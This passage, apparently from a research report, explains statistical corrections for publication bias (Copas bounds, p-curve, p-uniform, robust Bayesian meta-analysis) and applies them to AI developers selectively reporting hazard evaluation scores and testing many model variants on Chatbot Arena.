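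The analyst has to supply the spread, and published scores tend to understate it. Suppose a developer publishes exactly the lower half of its scores. If the true average is 30% and the spread is 16.3 points, the published scores average 17% and have a spread of only 9.9 points. An analyst who puts 9.9 into the formula gets a bound of 7.9 points on the bias and concludes that the true average is at most 25%, when it is actually 30%. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this weakness and recommends repeating the calculation for several values of $\tau$.

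They also show that selection on statistical significance can break the assumption about size. Suppose a treatment works in some places and does harm in others. Where it does harm, a large trial gives a clearly unfavourable result, which journals reject, while a small trial gives an ambiguous one that they might still publish. In a reanalysis of 14 trials of steroids for premature babies, the correction from one such selection rule exceeded the bound once the share published fell below 40%. Hu and colleagues calculate a wider bound that also covers rules of this kind. This bound has no simple formula, so they use a computer to search for the worst case. In most of their simulations, it was one to three times as wide as the original.

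Henmi and colleagues extend the bound to confidence intervals and p-values, and use it to find how many unpublished studies would overturn a conclusion. The conclusion is not trustworthy if one or two would be enough, but is robust if it would take an implausible number. They applied the method to the evidence that passive smoking causes lung cancer, and judged that selection had probably exaggerated the risk but was unlikely to account for all of it. An R package, *Statistical Methods for Sensitivity Analysis in Meta-Analysis*, includes both the Copas model and the 2004 bound.

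### How severe selection would have to be

A count of unpublished studies is one way to express the severity of selection. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, use a ratio. They assume that significant positive results are $\eta$ times as likely to be published as all others, and calculate how large $\eta$ would have to be to reduce the pooled estimate to some chosen value. If $\eta$ is 5, each published result from the disfavoured group stands for five times as many studies as a published result from the favoured group, so it gets five times its usual weight. With $w_i$ for the usual weights, $D$ for the disfavoured results and $F$ for the favoured ones,

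$$\hat\mu_\eta = \frac{\eta\sum_{D} w_i y_i + \sum_{F} w_i y_i}{\eta\sum_{D} w_i + \sum_{F} w_i}.$$

As $\eta$ grows, the estimate approaches the average of the disfavoured results alone, which is the worst case. Mathur and VanderWeele reanalysed 75 studies of violent video games and aggression, with a pooled correlation of 0.15. The 27 disfavoured studies averaged 0.08, so no amount of this kind of selection could reduce the estimate to zero. Reducing it to 0.10 would take an $\eta$ of 11, or 28 with random-effects weights.

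Whether 11 is plausible depends on how selective publication usually is. Mathur and VanderWeele estimated the ratio in 58 meta-analyses, each with at least 40 studies. It averaged 1.17, and they put the 95th percentile at 3.5 overall and 4.8 for leading psychology journals. Andrews and Kasy found a much higher ratio in psychology, more than 30. The estimates probably differ because meta-analysts also collect results that papers mention only in passing or that authors send on request. The plausible ratio therefore depends on whether one counts only headline results or everything a diligent reader can find.

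For a hazard evaluation, the disfavoured results are the scores above the threshold. Of the five invented scores in the previous section, only the 50% was above the threshold of 35%. The other four add up to 76%, and the unweighted average of all five is 25.2%. An analyst who would call the model dangerous if the true average exceeded 35% can give the one high score a weight of $\eta$ and solve $(76 + 50\eta)/(4+\eta) = 35$, which gives $\eta = 4.3$. The conclusion that the model is not dangerous therefore fails if the developer is more than 4.3 times as likely to publish a low score as a high one. An analyst who thinks the ratio could be higher than that should not rely on the average.

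This calculation is simple enough to do on paper, and Maier and colleagues recommend the approach when there are too few studies to estimate selection. But it relies heavily on a single published score of 50%. It also assumes that the developer is no more reluctant to publish a high score of 60% than one of 36%. If the developer is more reluctant, the true average is higher than the corrected one. If all the published scores are below the threshold, there is nothing to reweight, so the estimate is the same for every value of $\eta$. This looks like robustness, but it only means that the data contain no high scores.

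### Evaluations with few or no successes

Many of the scores that matter most for risk are close to zero. A score of 0 out of 20 has an estimated standard error of zero, which leaves the Copas propensity undefined. In the Copas-Jackson formula, a spread of zero would imply that selection cannot cause any bias. But the score is quite imprecise, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 tasks about one time in twenty.

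The usual repair is to add a small number to the successes and to the failures. Adding 0.5 to each turns zero out of 20 into 2.4%, while adding 0.1 gives 0.5%, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Copas‐Heckman‐Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare‐Event Meta‐Analysis*, avoid the repair by using the exact binomial probability of the observed count. If $\pi_i$ is the true success rate on evaluation $i$, the probability of no successes in 20 tasks is $(1-\pi_i)^{20}$, which is perfectly well defined. The rates vary between evaluations, and their log odds, $\theta_i = \log\{\pi_i/(1-\pi_i)\}$, follow a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The propensity for publication depends on the number of tasks $n_i$ in place of the standard error:

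$$z_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\sqrt{n_i} + \delta_i.$$

The analyst chooses one probability of publication for the smallest evaluation and another for the largest, and these determine $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. The analyst then estimates $\theta$, $\tau$ and the correlation $\rho$ by maximum likelihood, and repeats this for other pairs of probabilities.

In this version, $\rho$ links publication to the true rate $\theta_i$, whereas Copas linked it to the sampling error. The bias in the log odds is therefore $\rho\tau\lambda$, which grows with the variation between evaluations. This version suits cases where a developer withholds evaluations on which its AI model is really dangerous. Suppose the typical true rate is 4%, $\tau$ is 1 on the log-odds scale, and the developer publishes half of its evaluations. With $\rho = -0.5$, the typical true rate among published evaluations is 2.7%, and with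 $\rho = -1$ it is 1.8%. Unlike Copas's model, this version does not account for lucky or unlucky scores affecting publication.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. In one setting, there were 15 studies with 15 to 30 participants each, the true rate was about 12%, and studies with high rates were more likely to be published. The ordinary normal method gave the equivalent of about 15% even with all 15 studies. The exact method was almost exactly right with all 15 and gave 13% with only the published ones, and the correction brought this back to 12%. In this setting, the normal approximation caused more bias than selection did. However, the researchers gave the correction the true chances of publication, which a real analyst would not know. When they selected studies by p-value instead, none of the methods they tried removed the bias.

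Their analysis of infections from a type of catheter is closer to a set of hazard evaluations. Each study had 44 to 345 patients and between zero and six infections. The exact method gave an infection rate of 0.8% and the normal method 1.4%. Allowing for unpublished studies lowered the estimate under Zhou and colleagues' method but raised it under the original Copas-Shi model and under the p-value selection model from *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analysis of sparse data* (2024). None of the shifts was large, but an analyst who does not know how the selection works may not know which way to correct the estimate.

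If every published evaluation has zero successes, the likelihood is highest at a true rate of zero, whatever chances of publication the analyst assumes. Any higher estimate has to rely on information other than the published scores.

### Are larger AI evaluations likelier to be published?

All the Copas methods assume that larger studies are more likely to be published. Like the similar assumption behind funnel plots, this is more plausible for clinical trials than for AI tests. Size could still matter indirectly, because a larger test gives a more reliable score, and the score influences the decision to publish. Suppose again that a developer publishes every score of 35% or lower and 40% of higher scores.

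| True success rate | Chance of publication, 50 tasks | Chance of publication, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | More than 99% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% |

The Copas model assumes that larger tests are more likely to be published. This holds if the AI model is below the danger threshold, because a large test rarely produces an alarming score by chance. It fails if the AI model is above the threshold, because a large test is then more likely to reveal the danger and so less likely to be published. The analyst does not know which is the case.

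The analyst can avoid relying on the assumption about size by applying the Copas-Jackson bound separately to evaluations with about the same number of tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the analyst can instead set the two chances of publication to the same value and vary that value. Both approaches still require a plausible figure for the share of evaluations that went unpublished, which the analyst cannot estimate from the published scores.

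*Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) describes how medical researchers have estimated the Copas model's parameters using the planned number of patients in each trial, which trial registries often list even for trials that were never published in a journal. The equivalent for AI would be a list of every evaluation a developer ran, with the number of tasks in each. The developer's staff could compile one. Outside testers know which of their own tests a system card mentions, but not what else the developer ran.

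Without such a list, an analyst can compare a system card with the one before it. If the old card reported eight hacking evaluations and the new one reports five of them, the analyst might count three as unpublished. With true rates that vary by 15 points, the bound is then 9.9 points. This count may be too high if the developer stopped running the three tests, as may have happened with Anthropic's biology uplift trials, or too low if it ran others that never appeared in any card.

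People who have worked on system cards could also give a range for the share of results that the cards leave out. Reviewers often have such prior beliefs, and *A fully Bayesian application of the Copas selection model for publication bias* (Mavridis, Sutton and colleagues, 2013) builds them into the model as probability distributions. The final estimate then reflects the uncertainty in both the experts' beliefs and the data. But with five scores, most of the information about selection would come from the experts, so the analyst should publish the experts' ranges next to the result.

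## How does p-curve work, and which corrections recover a known truth?

The Copas methods need a plausible figure for the share of results that went unpublished. P-curve doesn't need one, because it uses only statistically significant results and assumes that journals are equally likely to publish any of them. In *P-Curve* (2014), Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed judging a literature by how its significant p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05.

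### The shape of the curve

If a drug does nothing, a trial has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, a 4% chance of one below 0.04, and so on. Each 0.01-wide band therefore contains 1% of all trials, so the curve of significant p-values is flat. If the drug works, very small p-values become more common than borderline ones. The table shows the distribution of significant p-values for three true effects, measured in standard errors.

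| p-value | No effect | Effect of 1 standard error | Effect of 2.8 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 74% |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 20% | 13% | 3% |

These shares stay the same however many insignificant trials a journal rejects. A flat curve suggests that a literature consists of chance results, and a curve concentrated near zero suggests that at least some of the effects are real.

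The shape also changes if researchers p-hack, meaning they try several analyses and report one that reaches significance. A researcher might run the test after every five participants and stop once the p-value drops below 0.05. Each new test reuses most of the old data, so its p-value is close to the previous one, which was above 0.05. The reported p-value is then often just below 0.05, and the curve rises toward 0.05. In a supplement to the paper, Simonsohn and colleagues show that discarding a failed study and starting afresh does not change the curve's shape.

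To test whether a curve is flat, the analyst divides each p-value by 0.05. If none of the studies has a real effect, the results should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The analyst then uses a method from the statistician Ronald Fisher, adding up the logarithms of these results and multiplying by -2 to get a statistic with a known distribution. For the six published drug trials in the funnel-plot example, the statistic is 21.8 and the p-value is 0.04, so luck combined with selective publication is an unlikely explanation for all six.

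### From the shape to an effect

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the effect. Suppose the true effect is $\mu$. For each published trial, the analyst calculates how likely a significant trial of that size would be to show an effect at least as large as the one observed:

$$q_i(\mu) = \frac{1-\Phi\left(\frac{y_i-\mu}{s_i}\right)}{1-\Phi\left(1.96-\frac{\mu}{s_i}\right)}.$$

If $\mu$ is right, the values of $q_i$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is too low, the observed effects are larger than expected and the values bunch near 0, and if it is too high, they bunch near 1.

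| Trial | Effect | Standard error | p-value | $q$ if true effect is 0 | $q$ if 0.30 | $q$ if 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.046 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
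| Average | | | | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

P-curve chooses the $\mu$ that minimizes the largest gap between these values and an even spread. This gives 0.29 here. The default version of p-uniform, a closely related method, chooses the $\mu$ at which the values average 0.5, which gives 0.28. Both are close to the true effect of 0.30. But a version of p-uniform that adds up logarithms gives 0.21, as does Hedges's 1984 model, which makes the same assumptions and uses maximum likelihood. Six p-values are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval from the default version of p-uniform runs from 0.01 to 0.47.

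P-curve's inventors tested it on experiments that 36 laboratories had repeated with identical materials, reporting every result. One experiment concerned the sunk-cost fallacy, people's reluctance to give up something they have paid for. The average effect was 0.46 standard deviations among the significant results, and p-curve corrected this to 0.30, close to the average of 0.31 across all the laboratories.

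That was a favourable test, because the inventors chose effects that hardly varied between laboratories. Suppose instead that half of all trials study a useless drug and half study one with an effect of 2.8 standard errors. About 2.5% of the useless-drug trials will reach significance in the right direction, compared with 80% of the others. The average true effect will be 2.7 standard errors among the significant trials and 1.4 among all trials. P-curve is meant to estimate the 2.7, since its inventors define the target as the effect expected from rerunning the studies in the curve. Van Aert and van Assen want to estimate the 1.4, so they count the difference as bias. A risk analyst who wants to know how a model does across all the tests a developer ran also needs the overall average.

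*Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* adds that p-curve sometimes behaves erratically and that p-uniform can give implausible negative estimates. The negative estimates occur when significant results have p-values just below 0.05, because such results resemble what selective publication would leave from a literature with no effect, or even an effect in the wrong direction.

Van Aert and van Assen designed a successor, p-uniform\*, to fix these problems. It keeps the insignificant results and allows true effects to vary. With $f$ and $P_i$ as in the three-parameter selection model, each published result contributes

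$$\frac{f(y_i)}{P_i}\ \text{ if significant}, \qquad \frac{f(y_i)}{1-P_i}\ \text{ if not}.$$

The method therefore compares each result only with other possible results on the same side of the cutoff. It does not use the number of results on each side, so it does not need to estimate the relative chance of publication, $\omega$.

An analyst could move the cutoff in p-uniform\* to a hazard threshold, as with the step function, but this would not help with a handful of scores. If all the evaluations have the same number of tasks, $\omega$ in the three-parameter model can always be set to match the numbers of scores above and below the cutoff exactly, so those counts carry no information about the average. The three-parameter model and p-uniform\* then have the same likelihood, apart from a constant. For the five invented scores of 4%, 16%, 22%, 34% and 50%, p-uniform\* would give the same interval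 as before, from about 8% to about 94%.

### The dispute over the tests

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, criticised p-curve's tests and its estimate of statistical power (the chance that a study reaches significance), but did not address its estimate of the effect. They reviewed 186 papers containing 270 p-curve analyses and found that 84% had declared the evidence sound and 4% had found a lack of evidence.

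Their most striking example involves a 2015 change to the test, in which its inventors replaced logarithms with values from the normal distribution. For three studies with z-statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, the newer test gives a p-value of 0.048, so the set passes. If the third researcher rounds 1.964 to 1.96, the p-value rises to 0.198 and the set fails. The original formula gives 0.001 in both cases. The newer formula turns a p-value close to 0.05 into an arbitrarily large number, which can cancel any amount of evidence from the other studies.

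Critics also call the p-curve test "inadmissible", meaning that some other test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some. Another criticism concerns a second test, which the p-curve software runs only on p-values below 0.025. If a study's p-value drops from above 0.025 to just below it, the evidence gets stronger, but the study now enters the second test as a borderline result and can turn a pass into a fail.

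Morey and Davis-Stober also object to the usual interpretation. Passing the test shows only that at least one study in the set has a real effect, but researchers often present it as showing that the literature as a whole is sound.

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepted that p-curve can have the statistical properties its critics describe but argued that they rarely matter. He simulated sets of about ten studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001, which should strengthen the evidence. The result got weaker in 0.2% to 2.8% of the simulations. He then added an eleventh study with a p-value of 0.04988, and the test's power fell by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. A study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a p-value that close to 0.05. The software also shows how the result changes without the highest p-values, so a careful user would notice that study's influence.

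Simonsohn defends the 2015 formula because it gives less weight to a single extreme result, which could come from an error or fraud. Five studies that each have a p-value of 0.01 pass the 2015 test (p = 0.03) but fail the older one (p = 0.097). A set with one p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045 fails the 2015 test but passes the older one. The preference is reasonable, but the 2015 test no longer quite tests its stated hypothesis that no study has an effect, since one overwhelming result is enough to disprove that.

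The argument about power is partly about which studies' average power p-curve should estimate. In Morey and Davis-Stober's example, effects vary widely, the average power of all studies is 66%, and p-curve converges on 87%. The studies that reached significance have an average power of about 81%, so p-curve is still 6 points too high for them, and more data will not remove that error. Simonsohn attributes such errors to a few studies with power near 100%, and reports errors of about one point without them.

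*Is z-curve just another p-curve* (Replication Index, 2026), written by an advocate of a rival method, reports that p-curve predicted a 91% success rate for a large project that repeated psychology experiments, but only 36% of the replications succeeded. Differences between the replications and the original experiments may explain some of that gap, but probably not all 55 points.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* (Statistical Modeling, 2025), agrees with the critics about the mathematics but thinks it useful to plot p-values and compare them with what full reporting would produce. He would not trust the tests or estimates from any of these methods. Simonsohn's defence of the tests is fairly convincing for a literature with dozens of p-values. With three or four, about as many as an analyst of AI uplift trials could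 hope to find, a single borderline result has much more influence.

### Which AI results have p-values?

System cards usually report a score as an estimate, without a hypothesis to test. A model that solves 22% of dangerous tasks can clearly solve some of them, so testing whether its true rate is zero would be pointless. An analyst could instead test whether the rate is below a hazard threshold, and collect the p-values of the scores significantly below it.

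For the five invented scores, this correction moves the estimate away from the true average. With 50 tasks each and a threshold of 35%, only the 4% and the 16% are significantly below the threshold. The 22% just misses, with a p-value of 0.054, and the 34% is far from significant. P-curve accepts results in one direction only, so it also leaves out the 50%, the one alarming score. Applying p-uniform's formula to the remaining two gives an average of about 11%, while the plain average of all five scores is 25% and the true average is 30%.

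P-curve can show that a set of low scores is unlikely to come from a model at the threshold that did badly by chance, but it cannot show that a developer chose tests on which the model is weak. Low scores on those tests would reflect the model's actual ability on them.

Randomised trials of human uplift suit p-curve better because they test a hypothesis and so produce p-values. But there are few of them on any one danger, and organisations disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, which is a different quantity.

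*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Some had AI models and the rest had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of the others (p = 0.76). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059).

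P-curve would discard both results because neither is significant, but the trial is still informative. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the task, so the AI group would have needed about 13 completions among 77 to show a significant difference. The trial could therefore have missed a doubling of the success rate, so it is evidence only against a very large effect.

Completion rates are also a problem for p-curve. Simonsohn and colleagues explain in their supplement that a comparison of two proportions can produce only certain p-values, and that the calculation p-curve needs depends on the true proportions, which are unknown. The problem is worst with small counts, such as four completions against five. P-curve also allows only one p-value from each group of participants, so a trial with several tasks contributes only one.

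Developers may also select results in the opposite direction from the one p-curve assumes. An academic journal may prefer a trial in which AI helps, but a developer may prefer to publish one in which AI makes no significant difference to a dangerous task. P-curve would then discard the results the developer chose to publish, leaving few to analyze. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. If researchers adopted it, the analyst would have to move p-curve's cutoff to 0.005, leaving even fewer results.

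### Corrections tested against a known answer

The invented drug trials have a true effect of 0.30, so they allow a first comparison of the corrections against a known answer. The table includes PET-PEESE, a popular extension of Egger's regression. It first uses the regression to predict the effect in an infinitely large study. If that effect differs significantly from zero, the analyst reruns the regression with the squared standard error in place of the standard error.

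| Method | Estimate from the six published trials |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.36 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.32 |
| P-curve | 0.29 |
| P-uniform | 0.28 |
| Hedges's 1984 selection model | 0.21 |
| PET-PEESE | 0.03 |

P-curve performs best in this example, but the conditions favor it because only significant results are published and every trial has the same true effect. A fair comparison needs many data sets and conditions less favorable to p-curve.

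*Correcting for Bias in Psychology* (Carter and colleagues, 2019) compared correction methods by simulating 432 combinations of conditions, varying the true effect, the heterogeneity, the number of studies (from 10 to 100), the severity of publication bias and the amount of p-hacking. No method was consistently best. Carter and colleagues advised analysts to report several methods and to consider which of the simulated conditions most resemble their own data. Van Aert and van Assen cite this work as evidence that p-curve and p-uniform overestimate when true effects vary, and that the three-parameter model is among the better methods. They also cite the economists Sanghyun Hong and Robert Reed, who found that the ranking of methods depends on the simulation's design and the measure of success.

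Van Aert and van Assen's own simulations, with 10,000 meta-analyses for each of 144 conditions and 50 people per group in every study, show how large the differences can be. The next table gives the percentage of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true average effect, which should be 95%. It covers the case where that average is zero but individual effects vary widely (standard deviation 0.35).

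| Method | 10 studies, none suppressed | 10 studies, 90% of insignificant results suppressed | 60 studies, none suppressed | 60 studies, 90% of insignificant results suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| P-uniform | 66% | 37% | 24% | 0% |
| P-uniform\* | 90% | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Three-parameter model | 92% | 90% | 94% | 94% |

More data makes p-uniform worse because its intervals narrow around the wrong value. Using p-uniform does harm even when journals publish everything. The three-parameter model and p-uniform\* do well when journals suppress 90% of nonsignificant results, but when journals suppress all of them, coverage with 60 studies falls to 86% and 50%, respectively. The researchers ensured that every simulated literature had at least one result on each side of the cutoff by swapping one in where needed.

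Replications test the corrections against real publication decisions, whereas in a simulation the researcher chooses the selection rule. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven and two colleagues matched 15 psychology meta-analyses with large replications of the same effects. The replicating laboratories had registered their plans in advance and reported everything, so selection could not distort their results. The meta-analysis's pooled estimate differed significantly from the replication in 12 of the 15 pairs, and on average it was almost three times as large. Trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and the three-parameter model did not substantially improve the meta-analytic estimates.

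This is the most worrying evidence against the corrections, but it doesn't show that selection was the only cause of the gap or that the methods estimated it wrongly. A meta-analysis covers many versions of an experiment, while a replication usually tests one. If that version produces a weaker effect than most, even a perfect correction for publication bias would leave a gap. The equivalent for AI evaluations would be an outside body repeating one test from a system card when the developer's average covers twenty.

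### Averaging over the methods

Since no method is always best, some statisticians combine them. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which František Bartoš and colleagues developed, fits 36 models to the same data. The models differ in whether there is an effect, whether true effects vary, and how publication works. The nine options for publication are no selection, six step functions and the two regressions in PET-PEESE. Each model starts with a prior probability, and the data then raise the weight of the models that predicted them well:

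$$\Pr(M_j \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\Pr(M_j)\,\Pr(\text{data}\mid M_j)}{\sum_k \Pr(M_k)\,\Pr(\text{data}\mid M_k)}.$$

The final estimate is the average of the models' estimates, using these weights. Bartoš and colleagues report that it compared well with single methods, both in simulations and when checked against preregistered replications.

The earlier table for the five invented scores gives a rough example. It listed a relative likelihood for each of five strengths of selection, with best-fitting averages from 20% to 55%. An analyst who considers all five strengths equally plausible in advance gets a weighted average of 33%. One who considers the two most severe strengths three times as plausible as the others gets 38%, and one who rules out any suppression of high scores gets 23%. (These figures use the likelihood at the best fit, whereas the full method averages it over all parameter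 values.) The data barely distinguish between the strengths, so the answer depends largely on the prior.

In 2024 Bartoš and colleagues applied the method to 68,517 meta-analyses in four fields. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Field | Meta-analyses | Median effect, before correction | Median effect, after correction | Median probability that an effect exists, before | Same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
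| Medicine | 67,386 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 38% | 30% |
| Environmental science | 199 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 99.8% | 71% |
| Psychology | 605 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 99% | 56% |
| Economics | 327 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 30% |

They concluded that economics has the most severe bias and medicine the least. Nobody knows the true effects here, so the method's estimates in the table cannot be checked against them. The medical meta-analyses contain only about nine estimates each, so their corrections depend heavily on the priors. Van Aert and van Assen also mention reanalyses that found only weak evidence of mild bias in psychology and medicine, possibly because many meta-analyses include secondary outcomes.

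These corrections range from about 30% of the effect in psychology to 65% in economics. That range is too wide to apply to AI, because an analyst has no good reason to assume that a developer's system card resembles economics more than psychology.

### How many results each method needs

| Method | Results needed | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| PET-PEESE | At least ten, of clearly different sizes | Small studies differ for other reasons, such as harder tasks |
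| Trim-and-fill | No agreed minimum, but ten for a readable funnel plot | The plot is lopsided by chance or because of difficulty |
| P-curve and p-uniform | Significant results only, preferably dozens | True effects vary, or several p-values lie just below 0.05 |
| Three-parameter model and p-uniform\* | About ten, with some on each side of the cutoff | Selection is mild, or all results lie on one side |
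| Step functions with several cutoffs | 10 to 15 in each interval | Results cluster at a cutoff |
| Copas model | No minimum, since the analyst supplies the strength of selection | Larger studies are less likely to reach print |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis | Runs on very few, but the prior then dominates | The prior is badly wrong |

Correcting for mild selection can make an estimate less accurate, because a correction reduces bias but adds noise. In van Aert and van Assen's simulations, when journals published half of the insignificant results, the uncorrected average was typically closer to the truth than any of the corrected estimates. The corrections helped when selection was severe.

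Correction probably wouldn't improve the estimate in the hazard example. The developer's suppression of high scores lowers the published average by 4.8 points, but the average of five scores would vary by about 7 points through chance alone. Estimating the selection from the same five scores would add more noise.

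## How much does testing many model variants and publishing the best one inflate a score?

The corrections described so far assume that each result's chance of publication depends only on its own value. That assumption fails when a developer tests 27 variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, because whether a score is published then depends on the other 26 as well.

A publication threshold usually leaves several results in print, and a selection model can learn something from how many lie on each side. Picking the maximum leaves a single number, and the selection function has no step to look for. If the scores of $k$ variants are independent and have the same distribution, with cumulative probability $F$, a score of $y$ gets into print only if the other $k-1$ are lower:

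$$w(y) = F(y)^{k-1}.$$

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, a score exactly equal to their true value has a one in 67 million chance of being the highest. The chance is about 1% for a score one standard error above the true value and 55% for a score two standard errors above it. The published score is therefore almost always higher than the true value.

### The size of the inflation

The largest of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution has an average value $m_k$, which is 0.56 for two draws and 2.00 for 27. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores are independent, the highest score is on average 2.0 standard errors too high.

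Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that each have a true success rate of 60%, using a test of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and the highest score will average about 70%. Using 1,000 tasks would reduce the inflation from 9.8 points to 3.1.

Variants of one model are rarely independent, because they share most of their training and answer the same questions. Luck that raises all their scores together doesn't help any of them win. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $r$, a share $r$ of the variance is common to all the variants and only the remaining $1-r$ can separate them. The inflation for a standard error of $s$ is therefore

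$$s\, m_k \sqrt{1-r}.$$

| Variants tested | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.46 | Correlation of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The table gives the inflation in standard errors. The inflation depends more on how correlated the variants' scores are than on how many variants the developer tested. Going from 27 to 100 variants adds only half a standard error, even when the scores are independent. An analyst who knows that a developer tested 27 variants, but not how correlated their scores were, can say only that the best score is probably between 0.6 and 2.0 standard errors too high.

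For dangerous abilities, the same selection means publishing the lowest score. Suppose every variant has a true success rate of 40% on a set of 50 dangerous tasks, and the hazard threshold is 35%. A single test has a 24% chance of scoring below the threshold. With 27 independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is 99.9%, and the lowest score averages about 26%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.90, the lowest averages about 36%, which is just above the threshold but still below the true rate.

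This bias arises only if the hazard score influences which result the developer publishes. A developer that chooses a variant for its programming ability and then reports that variant's score on dangerous tasks has not selected a hazard score that was favorable by chance. A cautious developer might publish the highest hazard score among its variants, which would make the published figure too high.

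### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. For a model facing equally good opponents, the standard error of its score after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

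Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 of these comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Another 14 models gave answers that did not identify their maker. On Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images, they found 16 more from Meta. According to the conference version of the paper, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which took second place.

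Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, as did the site's operators.

Singh and colleagues proved that the highest of several scores is, on average, above the average score whenever scores vary at all, and simulated the size of the effect. In the second version of their paper, a summary box still puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The 50-point figure is the better one because it comes from the revised simulation, which generates votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note defending Arena, had objected that the original plot only showed random draws from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen.

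In March 2025 the researchers also ran a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the gap is ordinary noise. A developer that can publish the higher-scoring copy still gains from that noise, so the result does not undermine the researchers' argument.

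Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators pointed out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, and said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. In their simulation, noise added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, but this gain shrank to zero as new users voted on the published model. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would mark the published model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

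The two sides' figures for the effect of noise alone are fairly close. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points, using the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ in place of $m_k$. That approximation is too high for small $k$. The exact average for 50 draws is 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, not far above the operators' figure of 11.

New votes remove this inflation slowly. If the site weights old and new votes equally, a bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes will still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more, when the provisional label would come off. Reducing it to about 1 point would take 27,000 votes beyond the first 3,000.

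A lucky score in a system card does not shrink over time, because the developer tests on a fixed set of tasks and the score stays in the document. It would shrink only if someone tested the published model again on new tasks and averaged the results.

### Better variants and luckier ones

Most of the disagreement is about gains from differences in variant quality rather than from noise. A 50-point gain from testing 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, but the sampling error is only 6.3 points. Most of the gain in the revised simulation therefore comes from assumed quality differences.

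*Feedback on Figure 7* defends testing many variants by arguing that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. If a developer tests 20 variants and releases the one users like most, users get a better model, and its higher score is mostly deserved.

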